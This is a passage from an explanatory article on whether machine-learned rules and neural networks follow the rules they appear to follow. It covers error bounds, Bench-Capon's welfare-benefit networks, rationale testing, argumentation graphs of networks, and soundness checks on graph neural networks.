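| Arithmetic in bases 16, 11 and 9 | 57.4% | 78.4% |
| Finding the function behind lists of numbers | 57.4% | 76.1% |

To check that the content of the rules mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones. Accuracy fell to 9.9 per cent on family relationships and 23.7 per cent on arithmetic. Their example of a learned rule, from before they randomized the conclusions, is 5 + A = E in base 16, which is false because A stands for ten and fifteen is written F. This may only be a misprint, but nobody needs to rely on a rule's record in arithmetic, because a calculator can check the rule directly.

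These results are for models from 2023, and the size of the effects is weak evidence about current models. Newer systems still propose rules and then filter them. *RLIE* (2025) has a language model propose rules and a language-model judge, which may abstain, apply each one to the training cases. It discards rules that apply too rarely and weights the rest with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) reverses the roles, with a program learning rules from network data, often thousands of them, and a language model picking out the meaningful ones. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a rule that fails its test goes back to the language model with the reason for the failure, and the model tries again, up to a limit.

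A rule that passes a filter can still make many errors. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports a rule for recognising Austrian city names that missed names with umlauts, hyphens or more than one word, such as Hagenberg im Mühlkreis.

### What a clean record proves

A rule that has been right in all 60 cases it applied to could still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 60 correct results in a row is (1 − p)^60, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.049. A rule that errs more often than that would have less than a one in twenty chance of such a record, so statisticians say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is at most about 5 per cent.

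The calculation assumes that somebody chose the rule before testing it. Mining programs instead test many rules and keep those with good records. If 1,000 rules each err 5 per cent of the time, each has a 0.95^60 chance, or about 4.6 per cent, of getting through 60 cases without a mistake. Around 46 of them should therefore have perfect records, even though they are no more accurate than the other 954.

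The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of a misleading result equally among all the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, each gets 0.00005, and solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.00005 gives p as about 0.152. For a candidate that makes no errors on the same 60 cases, the upper bound on the error rate therefore rises to about 15 per cent.

| Cases covered, no errors | Bound if the rule was fixed in advance | Bound if picked from 1,000 |
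|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 96% |
| 60 | 5% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

Real systems have allowed rules with as little support as the one in the first row. Zhu and colleagues tried minimum counts of one, two and three for admitting rules to the library. Sanches and colleagues set a minimum support of 0.2 on their ten records, so two records were enough to admit a rule. A rule with two correct cases and no errors could be wrong up to 78 per cent of the time, even if it had not been found by searching. Such thresholds may still produce a useful library, since accuracy on new questions did improve, but they don't establish that any particular rule in it is reliable.

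The number of candidates has to include every rule the program could have picked, not just those it printed. Bei and colleagues tested their methods on a table of Boston house prices with 14 attributes. If price is the conclusion and each of the other 13 attributes has two possible values, a premise can require either value of an attribute or leave that attribute out, which gives 3^13, or about 1.6 million, possible premises. A rule with no exceptions in 60 cases then has a bound of about 25 per cent.

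When a language model writes the rules, nobody can count the candidates, because it could have written almost any rule. The retries in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* add to the problem, because each new attempt is tested on samples the model has already seen. Developers can avoid this by setting aside cases that play no part in the search. If one chosen rule makes no errors on 60 of these fresh cases, the bound for that rule returns to 5 per cent, regardless of the earlier search. This works only once, because if the rule fails and the developers test a replacement on the same 60 cases, those cases are no longer fresh.

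### From one rule to a chain

Most justifications use several rules in a row, and a bound on each rule's error rate doesn't give a bound on the error rate of the chain. For example, a table might contain 1,000 birds, of which 40 are penguins and the rest can fly. The rule "penguins are birds" has no exceptions, and "birds fly" is wrong 4 per cent of the time. Together they lead from "Pingu is a penguin" to "Pingu flies". This chain is wrong for every penguin, even though each rule is at least 96 per cent accurate.

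The rate of 4 per cent is an average over all birds, whereas the chain applies only to penguins. In general, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the shares of all cases in which each rule applies and gives a false conclusion, and let c be the share in which the whole chain applies. Then:

error rate of the chain when it applies ≤ (e₁ + e₂ + …) / c

For the penguins, the bound is (0 + 0.04) / 0.04 = 1, which rules nothing out. If the chain applied to half of all the birds, the bound would be 8 per cent. Long chains tend to have a small c because a case must meet more conditions before the chain applies.

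Depending on its settings, a defeasible rule system could handle this example by learning the exception "penguins do not fly". Penguins make up 4 per cent of the table, so a minimum support of 0.2 would discard that rule. A threshold that filters out rules with too little evidence also removes rare exceptions.

The direct solution is to test the whole chain on cases where it applies. This works for chains that a system uses often, but ten rules can combine into far more than ten chains, and most of those will have few cases or none. Accuracy can also fall as problems get longer. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, GPT-4 used a library of base-11 rules learned from two-digit sums. It got 88.9 per cent of two-digit sums right but only 46.2 per cent of four-digit ones. Some of those mistakes may have come from applying true rules badly, since four-digit sums take more steps.

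### When the new cases are different

Every bound so far assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. This assumption can fail because the mix of cases changes. If somebody took the bird program to Antarctica, "birds fly" would be wrong most of the time, although the birds themselves had not changed. It can also fail because the rule itself stops being true. One of Vilone and Longo's data sets comes from the 1994 US census and concerns who earns more than $50,000 a year. Wages have risen so much since then that a rule with a perfect record on those data could be badly wrong today, and testing it on more people from 1994 would not reveal the problem.

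Sometimes the cases used to test a rule differ from the new ones from the start. A bank knows whether people repaid their loans only if it lent to them. Its data can support a rule about the customers it accepted, but it has no repayment records to support using that rule on people it would once have turned away.

A statistical bound therefore needs a stated date and population. Recent cases with known outcomes can show that a rule has begun to fail, but only after it has failed on some of them. For a 20-year loan, this may take a long time.

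### Different rules, same data

Even a large and representative set of cases may not determine which rules to learn. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2023), in *ABA Learning via ASP*, give an example about guilt. Defendants are innocent unless there is an argument that they are guilty. Alex, a liar, testified against Mary. Carol, who as far as anyone knows is honest, testified against David and John. Bob was away. The program should conclude that Mary and Bob are innocent and that David and John are not. Two sets of rules do this:

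- **Memorised:** Bob is innocent. David is guilty. John is guilty.
- **General:** People who were away are innocent. A defendant is guilty if a witness testified against them, unless the witness is a liar.

Both sets of rules classify all four people correctly. If Carol testifies against a new defendant, Susan, the memorised rules classify Susan as innocent and the general ones classify her as guilty.

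The difference matters even for David, although both sets of rules were learned from the same data and give the same verdict on him. If his lawyer proves that Carol lied, this defeats the argument against him under the general rules, and he goes free. Under the memorised rules he stays guilty, because "David is guilty" is a bare fact with no assumption he can contest.

Nobody would choose the memorised rules here, and De Angelis and colleagues design their program to avoid them. But a preference for general rules still leaves more than one candidate. "Anyone Carol testifies against is guilty" also fits the cases, and under that rule David would be guilty even after his lawyer had exposed Carol.

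More data help only if they include a case on which the candidates disagree. The result can also depend on the learning program. Bei and colleagues gave two programs the same pair of cases about the presumption of innocence. In the more likely case the person is innocent, and in the other the person is guilty and there is evidence. Their own program learned the expected arguments, such as that people are innocent by default. The other program, HeRO, learned that by default a person is innocent and there is evidence against them. It did so because it had correctly learned a pattern in how people filled in the records, which mentioned evidence only when there was some.

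How the data are prepared also matters. Bei and colleagues had to group numbers such as the price into ranges before HeRO could learn from the Boston house prices. Its accuracy on test data varied from about 50 to 95 per cent depending on the grouping. Higher accuracy isn't necessarily better, because the grouping also changes what the program has to predict. If 95 per cent of houses fall into the range "high price", a program that always answers "high price" is right 95 per cent of the time without explaining anything.

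### What people can add

Researchers who favour learned arguments can reply that the rules need not come from data alone. Explicit rules let people add knowledge of the subject that is missing from the data. Bei and colleagues suggest that experts could supply known causal relationships before learning starts and discard arguments afterwards, such as racially motivated ones. A lawyer could quickly reject HeRO's default about evidence, for example.

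Background knowledge does narrow the choice, and sometimes a program can't learn without it. ILASP at first found no rules that fitted the "acute" data set, because its vocabulary could not express any. After De Angelis and colleagues added terms for the assumptions and exceptions that their own program had invented, ILASP found a solution in about 37 seconds. But whoever supplies the vocabulary also determines which rules the program can find. For example, a program with no term for lying witnesses can't learn the exception that saved Mary, however many trials it learns from.

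Expert review has limits too. The physicians who worked with Clancey often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed, so an expert's approval or rejection may itself be hard to defend. Deleting a rule about race doesn't help much if a rule about postcodes picks out the same people. And if the rules are meant to describe a trained model, deleting one that experts object to makes the description less faithful. The model itself may need correcting, since Vilone and Longo note that a conflict between an extracted rule and expert knowledge can be an important sign that training went wrong.

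Open challenge brings in people who know about particular cases. David's lawyer only has to show that Carol did not tell the truth, without disputing how often witnesses do. If the program records the result, it also gains a case that distinguishes the general rule about witnesses from the rule about Carol. This works only if the rules allow exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. De Angelis and colleagues mention, as future work, adding an assumption to every background rule so that a program could learn exceptions to it. The challenges will not be a fair sample of the mistakes, because a bank's customers have a reason to complain about being wrongly refused but not about being wrongly accepted.

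## Can a model give right answers on the wrong rules?

A neural network doesn't output rules that experts or lawyers could challenge, so people usually judge it by its accuracy on new cases. But a network can be highly accurate and still have learned a badly wrong rule. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (1993) demonstrated this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* by training networks to decide claims for a fictional welfare benefit. He wrote the benefit's rules himself, so he could compare them with what the networks learned, which he couldn't have done for a real legal question that nobody fully understood.

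### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
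6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on 12 features of a case, because each year's contribution counts separately. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features to see whether they would confuse the networks. Half of the 2,400 training cases met every condition. For each condition, the other half contained 200 cases designed to fail it, with everything else about the claimant chosen at random.

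He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers between the input and the output. On 2,000 new cases they were right 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of the time, which he thought might be acceptable even in a legal application.

He then made up claimants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the benefit even to small children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it set the pension age far too low, with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance instead, all three networks granted the benefit to everybody.

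### Why accuracy hid the missing conditions

Most claimants who should have been refused failed several conditions at once. If a claimant was too young and also had too much money, a network could therefore refuse her based on her money alone.

Suppose a network checks only conditions 2 to 5. It correctly refuses the 800 claimants designed to fail one of those. Another 400 fail on age or distance, but their other details are random. Bench-Capon assumed that a random claimant has an even chance of meeting each condition, so one in 16 of the 400 meets all four conditions the network checks. The network wrongly grants the benefit to those 25 people and decides every other case correctly. Its accuracy over the 2,400 cases is 98.95 per cent, close to what the real networks achieved.

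A statistical bound of the kind that applies to explicit rules would not have exposed the problem. It would have correctly put the error rate on such cases at about 1 per cent, even though the networks gave the benefit to almost anyone who was ineligible only because they were too young.

Bench-Capon also tested the networks on cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. A network that checked four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83 per cent, so the networks must have been weak on some of those four as well.

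### Testing one condition at a time

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) turned this kind of check into a general method. The paper compares it to unit testing, in which programmers run one component of a program on inputs whose correct outputs they know. If a model is accurate enough to be worth examining, the tester builds a separate test set for each condition of interest. Every case in the set meets all the other conditions, so the right answer depends only on the condition under test.

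To test the age condition, one could start with a claimant who has paid all five contributions, is the patient's spouse, is in the UK, has £1,000, and lives 20 miles from the hospital where the spouse is an in-patient. The tester then changes only age and sex:

| Claimant | Correct answer | 1993 networks with one or two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 55 | Refuse | Grant |
| Woman, 60 | Grant | Grant |
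| Man, 60 | Refuse | Grant |
| Man, 65 | Grant | Grant |

The two 60-year-olds differ only in sex, so a network that follows the rule must treat them differently. The two men differ only in age. Testing only people who qualify would not have revealed the error, since these networks got both rows for qualifying people right.

Steging and colleagues used ages in multiples of five. A network that set the pension age for women at 58 would pass all their tests, because it would still refuse at 55 and grant at 60. More test cases would catch that mistake, but ruling out all such mistakes requires a proof that covers every possible input.

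### What the replication found

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, using both the original 2,400 training cases and a larger set of 50,000. They generated the data and trained the networks 50 times, then averaged the results. In the table, "ordinary" cases are like Bench-Capon's original ones. In "single-failure" cases, each ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. The accuracies come from *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and are for networks with one hidden layer.

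| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Refusing everybody would score 57.5 per cent on the age test and 50 per cent on the distance test. Despite its 99 per cent accuracy, the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases did worse than that on age and no better on distance.

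More data helped less than one might infer from the 99.8 per cent accuracy. Bench-Capon's assumption of even chances was conservative, because only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records meet the second condition, and in the replication only about three in ten random claimants had little enough capital. About 1.4 per cent of random claimants therefore meet conditions 2 to 5. A network that ignored age and distance would also be 99.8 per cent accurate, with about six errors in 2,400 cases.

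The networks could learn both conditions. Steging and colleagues simplified the benefit to depend only on age and distance, and removed the irrelevant features. Networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases then scored at least 97.7 per cent on both dedicated tests. The other four conditions had probably been a bigger obstacle than the irrelevant features, which Bench-Capon had found made little difference. Those four conditions let a network refuse most ineligible claimants without learning about age or distance.

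### Repairing the rule with different training cases

The single-failure rows of the table show the results of a fix, which is to train the network on claimants who fail only one condition. A network can't correctly refuse a claimant who fails only on age by checking her bank balance. Bench-Capon had retrained his networks on such cases in 1993. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two reached about 98 per cent on single-failure tests and stayed at about 99 per cent on ordinary ones.

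The networks' rules were still wrong. The retrained network had the right five-year gap between men and women, but it put pension age at 45 for women and 50 for men, so it would have granted the benefit to the 55-year-old woman and the 60-year-old man in the example. It also accepted claimants 40 miles away whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient. In the replication, training on 50,000 single-failure cases moved the pension ages to 60 and 65, but the network still got 1.5 per cent of the age tests and 2.8 per cent of the distance tests wrong.

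Ordinary accuracy would have been a bad way to choose between the networks. With 2,400 training cases, the network trained on ordinary cases scored 99.0 per cent and the other scored 96.1 per cent, even though the first had learned nothing useful about distance.

Real claims might resemble the single-failure cases more than the ordinary ones. Bench-Capon points out that people tend to apply only if they have some chance of qualifying, so those who fail may miss one or two conditions by a small margin. But this assumes that claimants understand the conditions, and he warns against relying on it when nobody knows the true rule.

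An expert can also repair rules by explaining mistakes. In *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which a program learned explicit rules from the welfare data and an expert explained why cases it had misclassified should fail. After six explanations, the rules were very accurate, apart from a slightly wrong distance. The rule learner HeRO also produced accurate rules for the benefit, but they left out the condition on contributions. Explicit rules, like a network, can therefore be accurate while missing a condition, but a reader who knows the benefit's requirements can find the omission without running tests.

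### The right features in the wrong rule

An easier check is to see which features influenced the output. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied this check to the welfare networks using LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP assigned distance about as much influence as the irrelevant features, and sex and patient status did not appear among the top 20, so someone who knew the rules could have seen that something was wrong.

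For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP rated distance and patient status as highly influential, but the network scored only 64.4 per cent on the distance test. It was using the right features but combining them incorrectly. A list of influential features can't show whether a network sets the distance limit at 50 miles or applies it in the right direction.

A low influence can also be correct. In one example, sex had little influence for an 84-year-old woman. It should have none, because she is past pension age for both sexes.

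### Tort law and human rights

Steging and colleagues also used a real part of Dutch law, on when someone must repair damage they caused, because a made-up benefit might be an unusually hard case. They expressed the law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 cases. One condition is that the act is imputable to the person, for instance because it was their fault.

Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to cover every kind of case, were right almost every time. Steging and colleagues then trained networks on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the cases. The network with three hidden layers still scored 98.2 per cent on the general test and 91.5 per cent on the imputability test. But 112 of the 128 cases in the imputability test are imputable, so a network that always answered "must repair" would score 87.5 per cent.

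On the other 16 cases, the network's average output was 0.875, where it should have been 0. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that it got 87.5 per cent of them wrong, but the accuracy allows only about 11 errors, or two-thirds of the 16. On either figure, the network usually output that people had to pay for damage that was not imputable to them.

The repair also worked on a larger legal model. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases from legal experts' model of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. The model has 32 yes-or-no facts and five issues, and all five issues must hold for there to be a violation. They scored networks with a correlation measure, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The original network scored 99.5 on ordinary cases but 93.1 and 94.9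 on the two most complicated issues. Training on cases that failed exactly one issue raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and slightly raised the score on ordinary cases.

Legal data are often scarce and contradictory. The tailored training helped most when there were few cases, and it still helped when the researchers reversed up to about 30 per cent of the facts in the training cases without changing the verdicts. But these cases were artificial. To use real judgments, experts would have had to read each one and record the 32 facts by hand.

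### What the tester has to know

Dedicated tests need a correct answer for each case, which comes from the true rule. Bench-Capon stresses that without prior knowledge of the benefit, nobody could have known that the conditions the networks had learned were incomplete. Yet if the whole rule is available, a programmer can write it down, as MYCIN's builders did, and do without the network.

A caseworker who knew nothing about the distance condition could still test whether the network had learned the age condition. They could take the record of a woman who had rightly received the benefit, change her age to 30, and check whether the network still classed her as eligible. This would test age alone because a successful claimant must already meet all the other conditions. But the caseworker would not think to change the distance without suspecting that it mattered.

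### Language models and real law

In some areas of real law, researchers can write down the true rule and check a language model's answers against it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares eight language models' decisions with those of a program that runs formally encoded rules. Some rules come from British naturalisation law and others are invented, including a statute on certifying spacecraft crews, though not every model was tested on every set. The failures were specific to long chains of exceptions, where an exception has its own exception. Mary's breakdown policy has a short chain like this. The weakness would be easy to miss in a test set where few claims depended on such exceptions, much as Bench-Capon's ordinary cases did not reveal the missing age condition.

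*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2026) presents a method for generating puzzles about conflicting arguments, with known answers and adjustable complexity. Leading language models often failed even simple puzzles, and reasoning models made mistakes on harder ones. The work first appeared in May 2025, so its error rates are poor evidence about current models, but the method can produce harder puzzles as models improve.

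Tests of this kind can also be used on rules that a machine has drafted from a statute. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares 58 generated decision models with the official ones in a government portal, using 13,080 test cases. In the best of five runs for each, 19 matched the official model on every case and another ten matched it on at least 90 per cent. Checking a generated model's structure was not a reliable substitute for running it. Of the generated models whose structure closely resembled the official one, 36 per cent gave the same answer in fewer than half of the cases.

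Many legal questions have no official model to run. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) instead has three people rate the reasoning that language models write for 22 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Among other things, they check whether it contains each of four steps that a good assessment should have. Three other language models rate the reasoning on a larger set of cases. The raters ignore the hidden reasoning that comes before the final answer, treating it like a student's rough notes. They can therefore judge whether the written argument is good, but a model could write all four steps well and still have reached its verdict some other way.

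## Can a trained network be shown to follow a stated rule?

Proving that a network follows a rule on every possible input requires analyzing its weights, because tests cover only selected cases. Some researchers rewrite the whole network as a graph of arguments. Others check whether any input could make the network break one stated rule.

### A network written as an argument graph

A multilayer perceptron, the type of network in the welfare experiments, consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A common choice is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1.

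Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that a quantitative argumentation framework can do exactly the same calculation. The translation works as follows:

- Each neuron becomes an argument.
- A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack.
- The logistic function of the neuron's bias becomes the argument's base score.
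- The neuron's output for a given case becomes the argument's final strength.

For an argument with base score b, whose supporters and attackers have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and whose incoming connections have weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

strength = logistic( ln(b / (1 − b)) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … )

The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias, so the formula gives the neuron's output. Suppose the neuron for "grant the loan" has a bias of 0, which makes its base score 0.5. A neuron with an output of 0.8 supports this claim with a weight of 2, and a neuron with an output of 0.5 attacks it with a weight of −3. The total is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the claim's strength is about 0.525.

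The translated graph produces the network's output on every input by the same steps, so it is faithful as well as accurate. But it doesn't make the network easier to understand, as Potyka acknowledges, because it is just as large and dense. Yin and colleagues tested their method for changing edge weights on graphs of this type, sized for tasks such as diagnosing diabetes from eight measurements. The largest had only 65 arguments but 904 attacks and supports between them.

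The arguments also lack content. In Mary's insurance dispute, anyone could read the argument that an exception applied because she was in the car, but a hidden neuron has only an output, and somebody has to work out what makes that output large. Rago reproduces a graph for a program that sorts news articles, in which one argument attacks the classification "Business". The argument stands for a filter inside the network that roughly military terms activate. The strength of the attack is an exact fact about the network, but "military terms" is a person's summary of the words that activate the filter.

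Base scores also lose some of their usual meaning. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, point out that a network's parameters start out random, so its base scores don't represent a prior judgement of how strong each argument is.

### What merging neurons costs

Hamed Ayoobi, Nico Potyka and Francesca Toni tackled the problem of size in *SpArX* (2023), which shrinks the network before translating it. The method has four steps:

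1. Run the network on a set of cases and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. Group the neurons in each layer that have similar outputs.
3. Replace each group with one neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are averages over the group, and its outgoing weights are sums.
4. Translate the smaller network into an argument graph.

Suppose two neurons each output 0.8 and support the loan with weights of 1 and 2. Together they contribute 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 to the total. One merged neuron with the same output and a weight of 3 also contributes 2.4. But if the two neurons output 0.9 and 0.7, they contribute 2.3, while a merged neuron that outputs their average, 0.8, still contributes 2.4. Small errors like this pass to the next layer, where merging adds more.

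Kim and Lee measure how much the smaller network differs from the original in two ways. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. Structural unfaithfulness does the same for each hidden neuron and the merged neuron that replaced it. A smaller network could have low input-output unfaithfulness but high structural unfaithfulness if it produced similar outputs through different internal computations.

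The original method chooses the groups in every layer using the outputs of the unmerged network. Kim and Lee instead merge one layer, recalculate the outputs that reach the next layer, and then choose that layer's groups. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, this lowered input-output unfaithfulness by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. Structural unfaithfulness fell only from 0.4342 to 0.4084. The experiment used a single data set of 569 breast tissue samples, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

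Even a heavily merged network can be hard to read. Kim and Lee define an explanation's cognitive complexity as the product of the number of neurons left in each hidden layer, which is also the number of routes through those layers. If merging left only two neurons in each layer, a network with 20 hidden layers would have more than a million routes.

An explanation of a merged graph usually highlights the most influential arguments, so it matters whether merging changes which arguments are most influential. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, compared influence scores before and after merging on four small data sets. Merging largely preserved the overall ranking of the arguments, but not the scores for individual attacks and supports, the relations that distinguish the graph from a list of important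 neurons.

The ten most influential arguments changed more than the overall ranking. When merging removed 90 per cent of the hidden neurons, between 47 and 75 per cent of the top ten remained. The highest figure comes from a data set about irises, with four measurements per flower, and may be little better than chance. If merging leaves ten hidden neurons, there are only 14 arguments including the measurements, and two top tens chosen at random would share about seven.

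Rago reports that *SpArX* was more faithful than the methods its developers compared it with, but the merged graph exactly describes only the merged network. How well it describes the original network depends on the cases used to group the neurons, and two neurons that behaved alike on those cases could behave differently on a new one.

### Checking one rule on every input

It is easier to prove that a network follows one rule than to prove how the whole network behaves. The best-developed methods apply to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Alice advises Bob" and "Bob is a graduate student". These databases always have gaps, so researchers train graph neural networks to predict the missing facts. Such a network represents each person or thing as a list of numbers and updates the list in several rounds, using the lists of its neighbours in the graph. It then scores each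 possible label and predicts those whose scores reach a threshold.

Suppose someone claims that a network follows this rule: if x advises y, and y is a graduate student, then x is a professor. For the rule to be sound, the network must obey it on every possible database. There are infinitely many of these, but Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, describe a test that can settle the question in a few runs:

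1. Invent as many people as the rule has variables. Here there are two, so call them a and b.
2. Create a database that contains only the rule's premises: a advises b, and b is a graduate student.
3. Run the network and check whether it predicts that a is a professor.
4. Repeat the test with one person in both roles: a advises a, and a is a graduate student.

The rule doesn't require x and y to be different people, and a database might contain an entry where they are the same, so the last step is reasonable even though it looks silly.

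If the network fails on either small database, that database is a counterexample and the rule is unsound. If it passes on both, the rule is sound as long as adding facts to a database can never lower the score for "professor". Any database that satisfies the premises contains a copy of one of the two small ones, possibly with different names, and may contain other facts too. Changing names doesn't affect the network's output, and the extra facts can't lower the score, so the network still makes the prediction.

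Without that condition, passing the test proves very little. Suppose the score for "professor" goes up by 3 for each graduate student a person advises and down by 0.01 for each course they take, and the threshold is 1. In the small database, a advises one student and takes no courses, so the score is 3 and the network predicts that a is a professor. If a also takes 201 courses, the score falls to 0.99 and the network no longer predicts this.

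Morris and colleagues inspect the weights to find out which labels meet the condition. Adding facts to the database never lowers a label's score if the network computes it with positive weights only on quantities that never fall and negative weights only on quantities that never rise. Their method checks this layer by layer, starting from the facts in the database. It also identifies labels whose scores can be made arbitrarily low by adding enough of the right facts. No rule with such a label as its conclusion can be sound.

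### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Morris and colleagues applied these tests to R-GCN, a widely used graph neural network. In some experiments, they took existing databases and added the consequences of known rules, such as "if x and y stand in relation R, they also stand in relation S". A network trained on these data could learn the rules from examples, and the researchers knew which rules to look for.

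The networks made accurate predictions, but added facts could lower every label's score without limit. No rule was sound for any of the R-GCNs trained in the standard way. The table compares them with networks in which the researchers set every negative weight to zero during training, so that added facts could never lower a score. "Rules sound" is the share of the exception-free added rules that were sound for the network.

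| Added rules | Standard: accuracy | Standard: rules sound | No negative weights: accuracy | No negative weights: rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, WordNet data | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Many simple implications, WordNet data | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Many simple implications, Freebase data | 98.87% | 0% | 99.67% | 51.9% |
| Implications with and without exceptions, WordNet data | 89.0% | 0% | 66.87% | 52% |

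As with the welfare networks, the third row shows that a network can be 99.67 per cent accurate on data containing many consequences of simple rules and still break almost half of those rules on some database.

A network's lack of sound rules may not matter much in practice. The proof shows only that adding enough facts would reverse a prediction, and the number required could be far larger than any real database would contain. A network that stops classifying someone as a professor after they take 201 courses would cause no trouble at a university where nobody takes more than 60. Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

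It can also be right for a network to withdraw a prediction when it receives more facts. For example, it should withdraw the prediction that Joe the bird flies if the added fact is that Joe is a penguin. The rule "birds fly" is therefore unsound for a network that has correctly learned that birds fly unless they are penguins. The rules in these tests can't contain "unless", so they can't express what the network has learned. Testing defeasible rules, which allow exceptions, would require a richer language, and Morris and colleagues plan to extend their method to one.

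The last row of the table shows what happens when a network has to learn exceptions but can't lower a score. Its accuracy drops to 66.87 per cent. Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, which sets only the smallest weights to zero, until more than a chosen share of the labels have scores that added facts can't lower. On the same data, the results were:

| Share of labels required | Accuracy | Rules sound |
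|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

The first step costs almost ten points of accuracy without making any of the added rules sound, though some other rules did become sound.

Removing negative weights can also raise accuracy. On NELL, a benchmark of facts gathered from the web, accuracy rose from 60.4 to 91.94 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the choice of threshold, because the data used to choose it contained few useful cases. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell slightly from 0.080 to 0.074.

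### Rules that don't match their model

Other systems, such as the neural models Neural-LP and DRUM, learn from knowledge graphs and produce explicit rules that researchers can extract. According to Morris and colleagues, studies published in 2022 and 2023 found that the extracted rules could be unsound, meaning they derived facts that the model didn't predict, and incomplete, meaning they missed facts that it did predict.

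A list of rules extracted from a model can be unsound or incomplete. Suppose a model predicts someone's nationality by adding up evidence. Being born in a country counts for 0.4, having an employer there counts for another 0.4, and the model predicts that nationality if the total reaches 0.5. The extracted rules "people born in a country have its nationality" and "people employed in a country have its nationality" would both be unsound, since neither piece of evidence is enough for the model. If the program leaves both out as too weak, the list is incomplete, because the model does predict that nationality for someone who was born and works in the country.

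The program could fix this by extracting one rule with both premises. Alternatively, the designers could make the model use only the strongest piece of evidence instead of the sum, so that each rule either suffices by itself or never affects the output. The same studies showed that Neural-LP and DRUM can be adapted so that their rules are sound and complete.

Rules can also exactly match some graph neural networks. If a network has no negative weights and combines neighbours by taking their maximum, a set of ordinary rules can reproduce all its predictions. If it sums them instead, the rules also need conditions requiring that neighbours be different from each other. For example, a network might classify someone as a professor only if they advise two students. Without a condition that the two students are different people, the corresponding rule would also apply to someone who advises only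 one.

Another approach is to choose a model whose design makes its rules easier to analyse. *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024) explains that some popular models can't represent quite simple rules. TransE can't distinguish the order of two relations in a rule. If it captures the rule that your mother's brother is your uncle, it also makes your brother's mother your uncle. BoxE can't represent rules that chain two relations at all, yet it scores well on the standard benchmarks.

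Pavlović and colleagues propose an alternative that represents each entity as a list of numbers. A relation requires certain numbers in the first entity's list to be no larger than certain numbers in the second's. These requirements chain together because if one number is at most a second, and the second is at most a third, the first is at most the third. Pavlović and colleagues prove that this design can represent any set of chain rules, without adding others, for conclusions that take up to a fixed number of steps. But the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training could produce different ones, and it approximates the exact zeros and ones used in the proof.

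### Absurd rules that a network really follows

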